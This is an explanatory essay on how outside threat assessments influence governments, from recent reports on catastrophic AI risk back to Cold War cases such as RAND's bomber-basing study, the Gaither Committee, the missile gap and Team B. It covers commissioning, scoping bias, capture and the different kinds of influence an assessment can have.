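# How externally commissioned threat assessments shape government judgment on catastrophic AI risk

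## What is an externally commissioned threat assessment?

In an externally commissioned threat assessment, a government asks people outside its regular analytic staff to judge a danger. Governments have commissioned such assessments of Soviet bombers, foreign missiles and, since 2022, artificial intelligence. The conclusions can differ sharply from those of the government's own analysts. In February 2024, Gladstone AI, a four-person company, delivered a report to the US State Department. *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) warned of AI risks "up to and including events that would lead to human extinction". Two years later, the annual public threat survey by the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) called AI a defining technology of the century and said that humans must keep control of it, but did not warn of extinction. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global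 threat in new report* (2026) observed that the survey treated AI mostly as a force acting on other threats.

The agencies were looking mainly at the next year and the contractors were not, so the difference between their conclusions does not by itself show that one group was alarmist or the other complacent. To compare two such documents, it helps to know who asked for each, what exactly they asked, and who was free to answer.

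The commissioner of an assessment is the official or body that requests it, and usually sets the question and budget and chooses the authors. Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI contributes to mass casualties, lasting loss of human control or comparable harm. Title 6 of the U.S. Code (*Domestic Security*) defines two related terms more narrowly. It limits "existential risk" to outcomes that would end in human extinction, and "global catastrophic risk" to events that would significantly harm or set back civilization at the global scale. An AI-assisted attack that killed a hundred thousand people in one country would be a catastrophe under the broader definition, but probably not under either statutory one.

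### The National Intelligence Estimate

Outside assessments in the United States have often competed with a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), the US intelligence agencies' most authoritative joint written judgment on a question. The National Intelligence Council (NIC), the group of senior analysts that produces NIEs, describes them as estimates of the likely course of future events and their implications for US policy. A senior executive official, a committee chair in Congress or a senior military official can request one, and the NIC can also start one itself, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *National Intelligence Estimates*. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* describes how an NIE is then produced. The NIC circulates an outline of the issues, one or more analysts write a draft, and senior officials from all the agencies negotiate over the text,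 which can take a long time. The agency heads and the Director of National Intelligence (before 2005, the Director of Central Intelligence) then consider the text together, and its conclusions express the Director's official position. An agency that disagrees can put its own view in a footnote. NIEs deal with foreign developments and do not weigh foreign forces against American ones.

### Forms of outside assessment

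The simplest form is the contractor report, such as *Defense in Depth*. An agency invites bids and pays a firm for a defined product, which the firm's staff research and sign. A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) has closer ties to the government. It is a privately run research body with a long-term government contract and special conflict-of-interest rules. Because its staff accept those rules, they can see official and proprietary data that an ordinary contractor usually cannot. RAND, a research corporation, runs several FFRDCs but also does work outside them with other funding, so a RAND report may not have been written under FFRDC rules.

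Competitive analysis means giving two teams the same evidence and comparing their conclusions. The best-known example is Team B, a panel of outside experts that the US government asked in 1976 to write an alternative to the National Intelligence Estimate on Soviet strategic forces. *Breaking the ONE* (Pulcini, 2022) reviews the panel's history. Congress can also prevent agencies from choosing who writes an assessment by creating a commission in law, with members nominated by congressional leaders. The Rumsfeld Commission, which reported on foreign ballistic missiles in 1998, was created this way.

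An international scientific panel is backed by many governments and works mostly from published research. The main example for AI is the International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. An AI company can also pay an outside organisation, called an external auditor, to check its safety claims and practices. Six American companies signed voluntary safety commitments with the White House in September 2026, as *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes. In December they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

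The usual arrangements look like this, though individual contracts and statutes vary:

| Form | Who pays | Who picks the authors | Who sees the evidence | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor report | The agency, for one product | The agency picks the firm; the firm picks its staff | The firm sees open sources, interviews and whatever the agency shares | Depends on the contract |
| FFRDC study | The sponsoring agency, over many years | The center's managers | Cleared staff see official and proprietary data | The center, after the sponsor's review |
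| Rival team | The government | Intelligence or White House officials | Team members see the official analysts' secret files | The government |
| Commission created by law | Congress | Mostly congressional leaders | Members with clearances see secret files | The commission, after a classification review |
| International scientific panel | One or several governments | A chair, with advisers whom governments nominate | The writers see mostly published research, as anyone can | The panel |
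| Company-paid audit | The company under review | The company | The auditor sees what the company opens to it | Depends on the contract, often with the company's consent |

When a company pays for an audit of itself, it has a role in every part of the process. A government that relies on such an audit is using the judgment of people it neither chose nor paid.

### From commission to use

Three things can distort an assessment between request and decision: advocacy, scoping bias and capture. Advocacy is arguing for a conclusion or policy that the author chose before weighing the evidence. Scoping bias is a slant caused by how the terms of reference limit the question, time period or evidence. Capture occurs when an assessor depends on an interested party for money, access, staff or future work, and this dependence biases its judgment. An honest author can still produce a report with severe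 scoping bias, and a reader who has only the finished text may never notice.

An assessment begins when someone persuades a government office that a threat is worth assessing, and that person may later bid for the work. TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI* reports that Gladstone's leaders had briefed the State Department bureau before it issued the tender they won. The briefing is weak evidence of advocacy, since officials can hardly commission work on a danger nobody has mentioned to them, but it did mean that the bureau heard the eventual winner's view of the problem before inviting bids. Officials also disagree about who may request an assessment. When a House bill for fiscal year 2008 would have required a National Intelligence Estimate on climate change, the Bush administration objected to fixing such requests in law, and negotiators in Congress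 dropped the requirement.

The terms of reference come next. They are the written statement of what an assessment must answer, over what period and with what access. This stage leaves the most room for scoping bias. When Congress ordered a recurring assessment of global catastrophic risk in 2022, it asked for expert estimates covering the next thirty years, with likelihood and consequences estimated separately. It also asked for a list of threats that included very improbable ones, and an explanation of whatever limited the estimates. Those terms require authors to discuss extinction, which they could leave out in good faith if the terms covered mainly the coming year.

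The terms can also exclude evidence, which can badly mislead readers, as it did before the 1991 Gulf War. In late 1990 US intelligence assessments predicted that a war against Iraq would last at least six months and cause many casualties. Several senators voted against authorising the war largely because of these assessments. The ground war ended in days. A former staff member later said that the Senate intelligence committee had never received an assessment of how American forces would fare against Iraqi ones, and had never learned that stealth aircraft would take part. Intelligence analysts traditionally do not assess their own side's plans and capabilities, and that omission mattered more here than anything they wrote about Iraq.

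The choice of authors can decide much of an assessment's outcome before the work begins. Team B's members were hardliners, and Pulcini reports the usual view that the panel's bias outweighed any merit in the exercise. Authors also choose whom to consult. Jeremie Harris of Gladstone said in GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction* that his team had sought out all the main groups with informed opinions, including sceptics, and had asked government weapons experts to attack its analysis. This is better than consulting only like-minded people, but the team chose whom to speak to, so its more than two hundred conversations are not a random sample and their number doesn't show how opinion in the field divides.

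Access creates a risk of capture. An assessor who needs a company's permission to test a model, or an agency's clearance to read a file, has a reason to stay on good terms with whoever grants it. This pressure exists even without a threat, as long as the assessor expects to need access again.

The pressures on a threat assessment during drafting depend on who writes it. The Congressional Research Service notes that agency interests can shape a National Intelligence Estimate, particularly when a judgment about a threat bears on the size and design of US forces. John McLaughlin, a deputy director of central intelligence who had run the estimates process, told the 9/11 Commission staff that negotiation watered down judgments. Outside authors avoid that negotiation, and they are also freer to recommend policy alongside their assessment of the threat. Harris and colleagues, for example, called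 their document a blueprint for government intervention. When a document does both, readers have trouble telling whether the plan followed from the size of the danger or influenced how the danger was described.

When a government releases an assessment, it chooses which parts to publish. In December 2007 the US government published the key judgments of a National Intelligence Estimate on Iran. The analysts had high confidence that Tehran had halted its nuclear weapons program in 2003, and moderate-to-high confidence that it was at least keeping the option open. People arguing for or against pressure on Iran could each quote the judgment that suited them. Two accurate labels can also give the same report very different amounts of authority. The first page of *Defense in Depth* carries a notice that its views are not those of the State Department or the government, yet TIME's headline called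 it a "Government-Commissioned Report".

In the last stage, when an assessment is used, its writers have little control over it. Senior intelligence officials who reviewed the government's work on Iraq in 2004 concluded that National Intelligence Estimates had seldom influenced policy much, though their customers had "often used them to promote their own agendas".

### Four kinds of influence

If customers use estimates in that way, a citation in a speech is poor evidence that an assessment changed anyone's mind. People tend to conflate four things when they call a report influential, and it helps to separate them.

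An assessment can change what officials believe. The Gulf War is a fairly good example, because the prediction of a long war seems to have led senators to vote against it. Sam Nunn, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, later said his vote had hurt his credibility and ended any thought of running for President. Historians need some record of what officials thought beforehand to show this kind of influence, and such records are often secret or missing.

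A change in the official method can remain after the people who made it have left. Analysts may start to ask what a country could build instead of what it will probably build, or to state their assumptions in a set form. Evidence of the change appears in later estimates, written by people who may never have read the original report. The method can change even when the outside assessors were wrong about the threat.

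Some assessments supply text for a policy. *Defense in Depth* contains five "lines of effort" and names for the new bodies that would carry them out, so an official could copy parts of it almost verbatim. Matching wording is the natural sign of such borrowing to look for, though two documents may share a phrase because both took it from another source. An official can also borrow a definition without accepting the forecast that came with it.

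Finally, an assessment can justify a decision already made. The best check is to compare dates. If a minister had settled on a policy in March, a report delivered in June did not cause it. Team B is harder to classify. According to Pulcini, observers at the time and later scholars have generally seen it as the Ford administration's attempt to appease opponents of the SALT II arms talks with the Soviet Union. If they are right, commissioning the panel served a political purpose regardless of what its members wrote.

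### Why catastrophic AI risk is hard to assess

Insurers can estimate the risk of fire by counting fires, but no one can estimate the risk of AI-caused catastrophes this way. A run of years without a catastrophe is very weak evidence that the risk is low. If the chance were a constant 1 percent a year, four years would pass without a catastrophe about 96 percent of the time. If it were 0.1 percent, the figure would be 99.6 percent. Four years without a catastrophe therefore favour the lower estimate by a factor of only about 1.04, although the two estimates differ tenfold.

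Expert opinion fills the gap. *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans…* (DiMolfetta, September 2026) reported a survey of people who had worked in government, nearly half of them in the Defense Department. The result matters because such people commission assessments and act on them. But it is weak evidence of how great the danger is, since no one can check the respondents' judgment against past cases of the same kind.

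The same gap makes it hard to judge the assessors. An assessor's false-alarm rate is how often it reports a serious threat when there is none. Without that rate, a record of correct warnings means little, because a panel that always warns of a threat will never miss a real one. Calculating the rate requires cases that turned out to be harmless. The Cold War eventually provided some, because historians could compare old forecasts of Soviet forces with what Moscow had built. Extinction warnings can't be tested this way, because if a government acts on one and nothing happens, the warning may have been false or the action may have worked.

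The pace of the technology is another difficulty. Harris and colleagues spent thirteen months on their action plan, and their worked example of a regulation used GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, as its yardstick. Congress asked for its catastrophic-risk assessment once every ten years. The Bulwark's *American Intelligence Is in Crisis. Where’s Congress?* reports that the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand has warned that frontier AI models will be capable of large-scale cyberattacks within months. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, November 2026) reported experts' view that superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as the following year. Because such scenarios are uncertain, the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) concluded that governments should concentrate on keeping policymakers informed and responding fast. That advice is sensible,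 but it leaves open how likely the scenarios are, which a commissioner usually wants to know.

AI companies hold much of the evidence. Their unreleased models, internal test results and records of near misses are on their own computers, and they have a commercial stake in what an assessor concludes from them. The United States built satellites to find the missiles the Soviet Union hid during the Cold War, but satellites can't reveal what is on a company's computers. The National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) process offers limited help because it covers foreign developments, and many of the most capable models are American. To learn what those models can do, officials have to ask the developers, legally require them to answer, or rely on outsiders to whom the developers have given access.

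## How did RAND and outside panels shape early Cold War estimates?

RAND was among the first outside organisations that the US government paid, year after year, to study military dangers. Project RAND began in 1946 as a contract between the Army Air Forces and the Douglas Aircraft Company. General Henry Arnold, who commanded the air forces, wanted to keep some of the civilian scientists who had helped win the war. According to RAND's *Our History*, the project's first assignment was to design a "world-circling spaceship" in three weeks. The deadline was short partly because of rivalry between the services. RAND's *Project AIR FORCE* (1996), a volume of staff essays, records that the Navy had already hired two contractors to report on satellites, and that Project RAND delivered its study two days before theirs.

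While RAND was part of the aircraft maker Douglas, it had a conflict of interest because it advised the Air Force on aircraft that Douglas might want to sell. In 1948 RAND became a separate non-profit corporation. The Ford Foundation gave it an interest-free loan and guaranteed a bank loan, which together provided $1 million in operating capital, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Ford Helps Privatize RAND*. The Air Force remained RAND's main customer.

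The Air Force contract was unusually loose. RAND's founders wanted it to cover nearly everything that concerned the Air Force, to have ready access to the service's decision-makers, and to stay clear of service doctrine and advocacy. RAND was also to choose its own subjects "as much as possible". RAND's own staff wrote the anniversary essays, which celebrate its independence but are fairly candid about the difficulties that came with it. In the late 1950s the Air Staff, the headquarters staff in Washington, held up the release of a RAND study of limited nuclear war because the results went against official thinking. Carl Builder, a RAND analyst, wrote that people with radical ideas had to get past sceptical colleagues and "a nervous management" before they could argue with the Air Force.

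### The bomber-basing study

In 1951 the Air Force asked RAND to help choose sites for new overseas bomber bases. The Air Force's jet bombers had short ranges and needed bases close to the Soviet Union. According to RAND's anniversary essays, Air Force planners assumed they would have enough warning of a Soviet attack to launch their own bombers first. They therefore expected RAND to tell them which sites would let bombers hit their targets most effectively.

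Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematical logician by training, led the RAND team that asked which system of bases would leave the most striking power after a Soviet attack. *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954), the full report known as R-266, starts from four distances: from a base to its targets, to the best places to enter Soviet air defences, to its sources of supply, and to the bases from which Soviet bombers could attack it. A base near its targets saves fuel and tankers but is also near the enemy.

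The team compared four ways of operating the same force, mainly about 1,600 medium-range B-47 bombers and reconnaissance aircraft. In wartime the bombers could operate from advanced overseas bases or from overseas bases further back. They could also fly from bases in the United States and refuel on the way, either from tankers in the air or on the ground at overseas stops. For each system, the analysts calculated the cost of destroying a given set of Soviet targets.

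A B-47 could attack a target about 1,750 nautical miles away and return without refuelling, but Soviet industrial targets lay 3,300 to more than 6,000 nautical miles from the American bases. Using tankers to extend the bomber's reach to 3,600 nautical miles tripled the cost of the system, and extending it to 5,200 multiplied the cost by ten. Equipping and supporting a ground refuelling base added only about 15 percent to the three-year cost of a bomber wing. In a summer campaign to destroy 80 percent of the industrial targets, the air-refuelled force cost 3.2 times as much as the ground-refuelled one.

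On those figures alone, advanced overseas bases would still have looked attractive. The analysts then calculated the effects of a Soviet attack. If the Soviet Union committed 120 atomic bombs to attacking bomber bases in the United States, 75 to 85 percent of the medium bombers would be lost without adequate warning. With adequate warning, the bombers could fly away, and losses would fall below 20 percent. Bombers overseas would be more vulnerable because most of the planned bases were close to the sea and could expect very little warning. A few bombs would destroy most of the aircraft that had survived at home and then moved to those bases.

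The team also evaluated ways of protecting the overseas bases by their cost per surviving bomber, which is the cost per bomber bought divided by the share that survive. A package of radar, fighters, dispersal and blast protection raised the cost per bomber bought by 30 percent but cut the cost per surviving bomber by 35 percent. This implies that the share surviving doubled (1.30 / 0.65 = 2). The team still advised against relying on such defences, because Soviet planners could cancel the gain by building more or larger bombs, and no one in Washington knew how many they would have.

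Wohlstetter and colleagues therefore preferred to keep the bombers in the United States and refuel them on the ground overseas. A bomber would spend only two or three hours at a stop near enemy territory, and feints and dummy aircraft would make it hard to catch there. At home, a suspicious radar pattern would automatically trigger an evacuation, and the threshold would be low enough to cause two or three practice flights a year. This system did best in the comparison, and its advantage depended much less on a correct estimate of Soviet strength than the other systems' advantages did.

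The Air Force heard all this well before the full report appeared. In 1952, General Hoyt Vandenberg, its chief of staff, had asked RAND to speed up the work. The team finished a short secret summary in March 1953 and briefed it throughout the Air Staff and at several commands, according to RAND's follow-up study, *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956). An Air Staff committee finished its own review that September. RAND later listed it among several studies that had concluded that a feasible attack on the bomber force would be devastating.

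### How much did the Air Force change?

The Air Force took RAND's account of the problem more seriously than its proposed solution. Over the following years it dispersed bombers to more bases, improved its warning and kept part of the force on alert. But it kept buying tankers and chose air refuelling, which RAND had found too expensive. The journalist Fred Kaplan, in his history *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983), gave two reasons. Soviet hydrogen bombs made the proposed refuelling stops more vulnerable than R-266 had assumed, and General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the bombers, wanted long-range B-52s that did not depend on foreign bases.

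It is also hard to tell how much of the change would have happened anyway. Wohlstetter and colleagues wrote in 1954 that the Air Force's plans already contained many elements of their preferred system and were moving closer to it. Their briefings, which had been under way for a year, may have caused some of that movement, but they linked the change in plans to a growing nuclear stockpile. The briefings had plainly not solved the problem, since RAND still described it as critical in 1956, three years later, and judged that a well-planned surprise attack could prevent any sizable American retaliation. RAND asked for some fifty further measures, at about 5 percent of the planned spending on the bomber force and its defence.

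The anniversary essays make R-266's advice look closer to the Air Force's eventual decision than it was. Builder wrote that the team's solution would have made the Air Force rely more on long-range bombers and tankers. That is roughly what the Air Force did, but R-266 had recommended roughly the planned number of bombers and somewhat fewer tankers. Readers should allow for this tendency in an organisation's account of its own influence.

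The stronger case for RAND's influence is that it changed planners' methods. Before R-266, they had treated base vulnerability as a lesser issue. Afterwards, they routinely asked whether any nuclear force could survive a first strike and retaliate. Henry Rowen, who co-wrote the study, used the same reasoning around 1960 to argue for moving Atlas missiles from above-ground launchers into protected silos, and the Air Force agreed.

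### The Gaither Committee

In 1957 a panel originally formed to study civil defence brought the same concern about vulnerability to President Eisenhower. The federal civil defence agency had proposed a national system of shelters costing about $32 billion. Eisenhower's National Security Council wanted an outside opinion before deciding, and the White House appointed a panel of businessmen, scientists and former officials. Their task was to determine which measures would best protect civilians in a nuclear war, relative to their cost. H. Rowan Gaither, a lawyer who chaired RAND's board, led the panel until he fell ill. Two businessmen, Robert Sprague and William Foster, then took over, and Paul Nitze, a former State Department planner, drafted much of the report.

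The members soon decided they could not answer the question as asked. Shelters save lives only if there is a war, and the members thought the chance of war depended on whether American bombers could survive a surprise attack. They therefore also examined American retaliatory forces and the economic consequences of a larger defence effort. Several RAND researchers contributed to the work. The reasoning is sound, since a government with a fixed budget has to choose between shelters and safer bombers. But Eisenhower had commissioned advice on one agency's budget request, and because the members widened the subject, he received a judgment on his whole defence policy.

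The panel delivered its report, *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age*, on 7 November 1957, a month after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The report warned that the threat might become critical in 1959 or early 1960, when Soviet intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) could catch American bombers on the ground. It proposed about $44 billion of extra spending over five years, which would have raised the annual defence budget of about $38 billion by nearly a quarter. Fallout shelters were the largest single item. The report also recommended increasing the planned American ICBM force from 80 to 600 missiles.

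Eisenhower declined to follow most of the panel's advice, including the shelter program. He thought the proposed spending would harm the economy if sustained. He also had access to photographs that American U-2 aircraft had been taking of the Soviet Union since 1956, and the panel as a group did not have access to them. In January 1958 he asked Congress for about $1.3 billion more in defence money for the current year, partly to disperse bombers and build missile-warning radars. Those measures resemble the panel's advice, but Sputnik had also created pressure for them, and some were already in preparation.

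By then the report had leaked. On 20 December 1957 the *Washington Post* reported that the secret document described the United States as in the gravest danger in its history. Senators asked for the text and Eisenhower refused, so the public argued for years about a report it could not read. The government released it only in 1973. The leak let Eisenhower's critics cite an expert panel he had appointed himself, a political use he had tried to prevent.

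### The missile gap

The Gaither panel assumed a rapid Soviet missile program when it set its date of greatest danger, and the official estimators soon assumed one too. In *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, Raymond Garthoff, who worked on Soviet estimates at the CIA in those years, later compared the forecasts with what the Soviet Union had built. He found that the National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs) of 1954 to early 1957 were close to the truth in expecting the first operational Soviet ICBMs in 1960 or 1961. After the first Soviet ICBM test and Sputnik, the agencies brought the date forward to 1958 or 1959 and forecast a large build-up, which he calls a "somewhat panicked reaction".

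The table shows the upper end of each forecast, and all figures are for launchers ready for use. The forecasts and outcomes come from Garthoff, except the September 1961 range, which comes from NIE 11-8/1-61.

| Date and source of estimate | Soviet ICBM launchers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957, national estimate | Up to 500 by mid-1961 | 4 in 1961 |
| August 1960, national estimate | Up to 700 by mid-1963 | No more than 209 |
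| December 1960, Air Force view | Up to 950 by mid-1964 | No more than 209 |
| June 1961, Air Force view | Up to 1,450 by mid-1966 | Not reached until 1971 |
| September 1961, national estimate | 10 to 25 already in place | 4 in 1961 |

The numbers collapsed mainly because satellite photographs taken during 1961 showed that Soviet leaders had deployed only a handful of their first, bulky ICBM and were waiting for a better one. John F. Kennedy had made the missile gap an issue in the 1960 presidential campaign, and he was President by the time the September estimate appeared.

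The error came partly from too little information and partly from a preference for worst-case assumptions. Analysts thought these assumptions prudent because an underestimate might bring disaster, while an overestimate would only waste money. During 1958 and 1959 the Soviet Union stopped testing ICBMs for a long period. The CIA, the Army and the Navy took this as a sign of technical trouble, while the Air Force took it as a sign that the missile worked and that deployment had begun. The Air Force had the most to gain from a large Soviet threat, because it would operate most of the missiles bought in response. The Army and Navy made the lowest and most accurate forecasts, but their accuracy is not good evidence that they were disinterested, because they competed with the Air Force for money and stood to gain from a small Soviet threat.

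The estimators also underestimated some Soviet forces. In 1960 they expected the Soviet Union to deploy about 250 launchers for medium- and intermediate-range missiles, which could reach Europe and Asia but not America, but it deployed 709. Garthoff attributes this error to American analysts projecting their own priorities onto Soviet planners. The analysts thought mainly about strikes between the two homelands, while Soviet planners were at least as worried about the nuclear forces on their borders. Analysts who were simply prone to alarm would tend to overestimate both these missiles and intercontinental ones.

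### What the outsiders added and what they inflated

The outsiders' most useful contribution was to show how easily American bombers could be destroyed, which the NIEs were not designed to assess. NIEs left out American forces, so even a perfectly accurate estimate of Soviet bombers would not have revealed the problem. R-266 put both sides into one calculation and tested its conclusion against different levels of Soviet strength. The Air Force could therefore act on it without first settling how many bombs Moscow had, which made it more useful than a single forecast.

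RAND's 1956 study is also good evidence that an Air Force contractor could resist the Air Force's interests. It appeared during the "bomber gap", when intelligence agencies were projecting 700 to 800 Soviet heavy bombers. The Soviet Union never had more than 150, not counting about 50 fitted out as tankers. A call to match the projected force would have helped the Air Force, but RAND wrote that matching the Russians plane for plane was irrelevant to deterrence in the strict sense, and that its study had nothing to contribute on whether the country needed more B-52s.

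RAND also helped develop satellite reconnaissance, which later made it possible to correct the missile estimates. Its work on observation satellites began with the 1946 spaceship report and led to a detailed design study in 1954. Some of its later ideas informed discussions of CORONA, the satellite program whose pictures ended the belief in a missile gap, although the final CORONA design differed from RAND's proposal.

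The outsiders mostly exaggerated the urgency of the threat. The Gaither panel expected a possibly critical threat by early 1960, but in 1961 the Soviet Union had only four ICBMs in place. Much of the problem came from inferring how soon an attack might come from how much damage it could do. R-266 calculated the damage if Soviet leaders committed 120 bombs to American bases, but did not estimate how likely they were to do so. People who heard only the damage figures could easily assume that the probability was high.

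The panel's agreement with RAND was also weaker confirmation than it seemed, because RAND researchers had helped with the panel's work. When one assessment draws on another, both can contain the same mistake about Soviet intentions or forces. On the missile gap, though, outsiders did no worse than the government's own analysts. The official forecast of 500 missiles came a month after the Gaither report, and the Air Force was still forecasting large numbers in June 1961. Outside experts were not always the more alarmed party, nor did they always err in the same direction. In the 1970s, Wohlstetter attacked the NIEs for forecasting too few Soviet missiles.

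### The rules for research centers today

RAND's arrangement with the Air Force survives in Project AIR FORCE, which is now a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC). FFRDCs get privileged access to data. In return, the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for US government contracts, requires them to act in the public interest with objectivity and independence, stay free of organisational conflicts of interest, and disclose their affairs fully to the sponsoring agency. An FFRDC may not use its access to compete with private firms or bid against them for ordinary federal contracts, though its parent organisation may still bid as part of its non-FFRDC work.

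These rules deal well with the conflict RAND had at Douglas, where an adviser's owner might sell what the adviser recommended. In the 1950s Frank Collbohm, RAND's president, went further than any rule required. When officials asked him informally whether RAND might take over the engineering management of the ICBM program, he refused because he thought it would change RAND unacceptably. Managing the program would have given RAND a stake in later assessments of whether the country needed more missiles.

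The rules do much less to limit a center's dependence on its sponsor. The sponsoring agency normally signs an agreement of up to five years. Before renewing it, the agency itself reviews the center, including whether it has stayed objective and independent. When the agency also supplies most of the money, a center can follow all the conflict-of-interest rules and still have good reason to avoid findings the agency would dislike. A long contract reduces the pressure in any one year because a single quarrel is unlikely to end it, and RAND's early record suggests that this helped.

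A second source of money also helps, though it brings its own obligations. In 1952 the Ford Foundation enlarged its loan to RAND so that RAND could take on research beyond its Air Force work. In the 1960s several RAND analysts joined Robert McNamara's Defense Department and changed how it judged the military services' proposals, which sometimes strained RAND's relations with the Air Force. When RAND later studied AI, private donors supplied part of the money, and critics asked about the donors' influence as well as the government's.

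## What did Team B do, was it right, and did it change policy?

American estimators forecast far too many Soviet missiles before 1961, then too few for the rest of the decade. An October 1964 NIE forecast that the Soviet Union would have 400 to 700 ICBM launchers by mid-1970, but it had 1,371. Even the Air Force, which usually dissented with higher estimates, had forecast no more than 900. Garthoff traces the error to an assumption that Soviet leaders would want only enough missiles to deter an attack. He finds the assumption hard to understand, because the United States also wanted mainly to deter and had already opted for more than 1,000 ICBMs.

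By the early 1970s the estimates had caught up with the actual number of Soviet missiles, and a 1972 arms agreement froze the number of launchers for five years. Critics then turned from how many missiles the Soviet Union had to why it wanted them. If Soviet leaders wanted superiority, détente (the policy of easing tension through agreements) might be helping them get it. Wohlstetter, who had led RAND's bomber-basing study, published an attack on the estimates in 1974. According to Pulcini, it prompted Daniel Graham, the new head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, to formally ask that the administration address the estimates' shortcomings.

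### How the exercise came about

Officials had been discussing an outside check on the estimates for years. In 1966 Henry Owen, who ran the State Department's policy planning staff, suggested that a "Wise Man's Group" of insiders and outsiders reconsider Soviet intentions. Spurgeon Keeny of the National Security Council staff dismissed the idea as "another Gaither panel".

The proposal that succeeded came from the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of mostly private citizens who reviewed the intelligence agencies' work for the President. The physicist Edward Teller was a member. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978) describes what happened. In August 1975 the board's chairman, the retired admiral George Anderson, asked President Ford to authorise a "competitive analysis" of the Soviet threat. William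 Colby, the Director of Central Intelligence, replied with the agency chiefs' unanimous support that the board should first examine an estimate already in progress. The board did so, found weaknesses, and asked again in April 1976. George H. W. Bush, who had by then replaced Colby, agreed, and by June he and the board had settled the ground rules.

Pulcini writes that Ford gave in to the board because hard-liners in the Republican Party were challenging him for the 1976 presidential nomination. The timing fits, but a new director who was less attached to the existing estimates would also explain the change. Either explanation could be true even if no one in the White House believed the estimates were wrong.

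### Three panels and one set of files

The exercise had three outside panels, one each on the accuracy of Soviet missiles, Soviet defences against low-flying aircraft, and Soviet strategic objectives. All three could examine the data available to the official estimators, who became known as Team A. Most writers use "Team B" to mean only the objectives panel, led by Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia.

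Pipes's panel wrote in Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) that its task was to determine whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious, and so more threatening, than the NIE authors thought. If so, the panel was to explain why the estimates had gone wrong. CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* describes the purpose similarly, as a test of whether the data could reasonably support a more threatening view.

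When evidence about a secretive government is ambiguous, capable analysts can usually make a good case either that it is aggressive or that it is cautious, so a good case for aggression is weak evidence that the government is aggressive. No one asked a third team to see whether Soviet aims might be more modest than the estimators believed.

The choice of panel members tilted the exercise further. The advisory board had already concluded that the estimates were too low, and its members took an active part in the selection. Pipes and his colleagues wrote openly that the organisers had picked people known for "a more somber view" of the Soviet threat. Graham, by then retired, and Thomas Wolfe of RAND were two of the five principal members. The five advisers included Paul Nitze, who had drafted much of the Gaither report, and Paul Wolfowitz of the government's arms control agency. The experts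 who briefed the panel included George Keegan, the Air Force intelligence chief who was then pressing similar views inside the official process, and Sherman Kent, who had run the estimates office for many years.

The panel first met on 18 August 1976, according to CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976). Its members had at most twelve weeks to absorb a vast amount of material and write a report, and they admitted that this was not enough time. The official estimators, known as Team A, had started earlier in the year, were writing about a much wider range of subjects, and disagreed among themselves. Senator Gary Hart, in his separate comments on the Senate review, pointed out that the Defense Department had more people on Team A than either the CIA or the State Department. The exercise therefore set a panel with one outlook against a committee that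 already contained several.

The two sides worked separately, with occasional contact, until the panels had first drafts. They then met formally three times. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that the meetings on technical questions went best, with real give-and-take, and that the technical panels made a constructive contribution. The discussion of Soviet objectives was more heated and settled less. The intelligence agencies made matters worse by sending fairly junior specialists to argue with Pipes, Nitze and other prominent figures.

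The subject probably accounts for much of the difference. People who disagree about a missile's accuracy can examine the same flight tests and find the step where their calculations diverge. There is no similar test for whether Soviet leaders expect to win a nuclear war, and either side can read a speech or a new missile as support for its view.

### How the panel inferred intentions

Pipes's panel began by criticizing American intelligence methods. Most of the evidence came from satellites and listening posts, which could show what weapons the Soviet Union had but not why it had built them. The estimators needed some idea of Soviet purposes to make sense of the weapons. Because they seldom spelled it out, they fell back on the American assumptions that war is abnormal, that nuclear war would be suicide, and that any government would prefer to spend its money on living standards. The panel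 called this "mirror-imaging" and considered it perhaps the most serious cause of error in the estimates.

To replace those assumptions, the panel turned to Russian history, Soviet military writing, the structure of the Soviet state and the speeches its leaders made at home. It also judged Soviet weapons programs by their combined effect. An estimator who looked at air defence, civil defence and anti-submarine research separately might reasonably dismiss each as too weak to matter, but the panel thought that together they pointed to a plan for fighting and surviving a nuclear war.

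The panel concluded from this that Soviet leaders sought "global Soviet hegemony", wanted the greatest strategic superiority they could get, and saw détente and arms control as ways to compete more effectively. It thought a relatively short-term threat might peak between about 1980 and 1983. It also wrote that the Soviet Union might expect to gain enough military superiority within ten years to challenge vital Western interests directly.

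The panel's complaint about hidden assumptions was sound, and the 1964 forecast is a clear example. But the panel read evidence in a way that let almost nothing count against its own view. It took conciliatory remarks to Westerners as attempts at influence but aggressive speeches to Soviet audiences as sincere, arguing that a dictatorship that misled its own officials would confuse them. It attributed Soviet leaders' caution mostly to military weakness and expected the caution to fade as they grew stronger. Much of this evidence would have been the same if the Soviet Union had had modest aims.

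The weakness is clearest in the panel's treatment of anti-submarine warfare. American missile submarines were the hardest part of the nuclear force to destroy, because the Soviet navy could not find them in the open ocean. The NIE gave it little chance of learning to do so within ten years. Team B pointed to heavy Soviet spending on research into ways of detecting submarines without sound. It called the apparent lack of a working system "difficult to understand" and suggested this could mean the Soviet navy had already deployed one.

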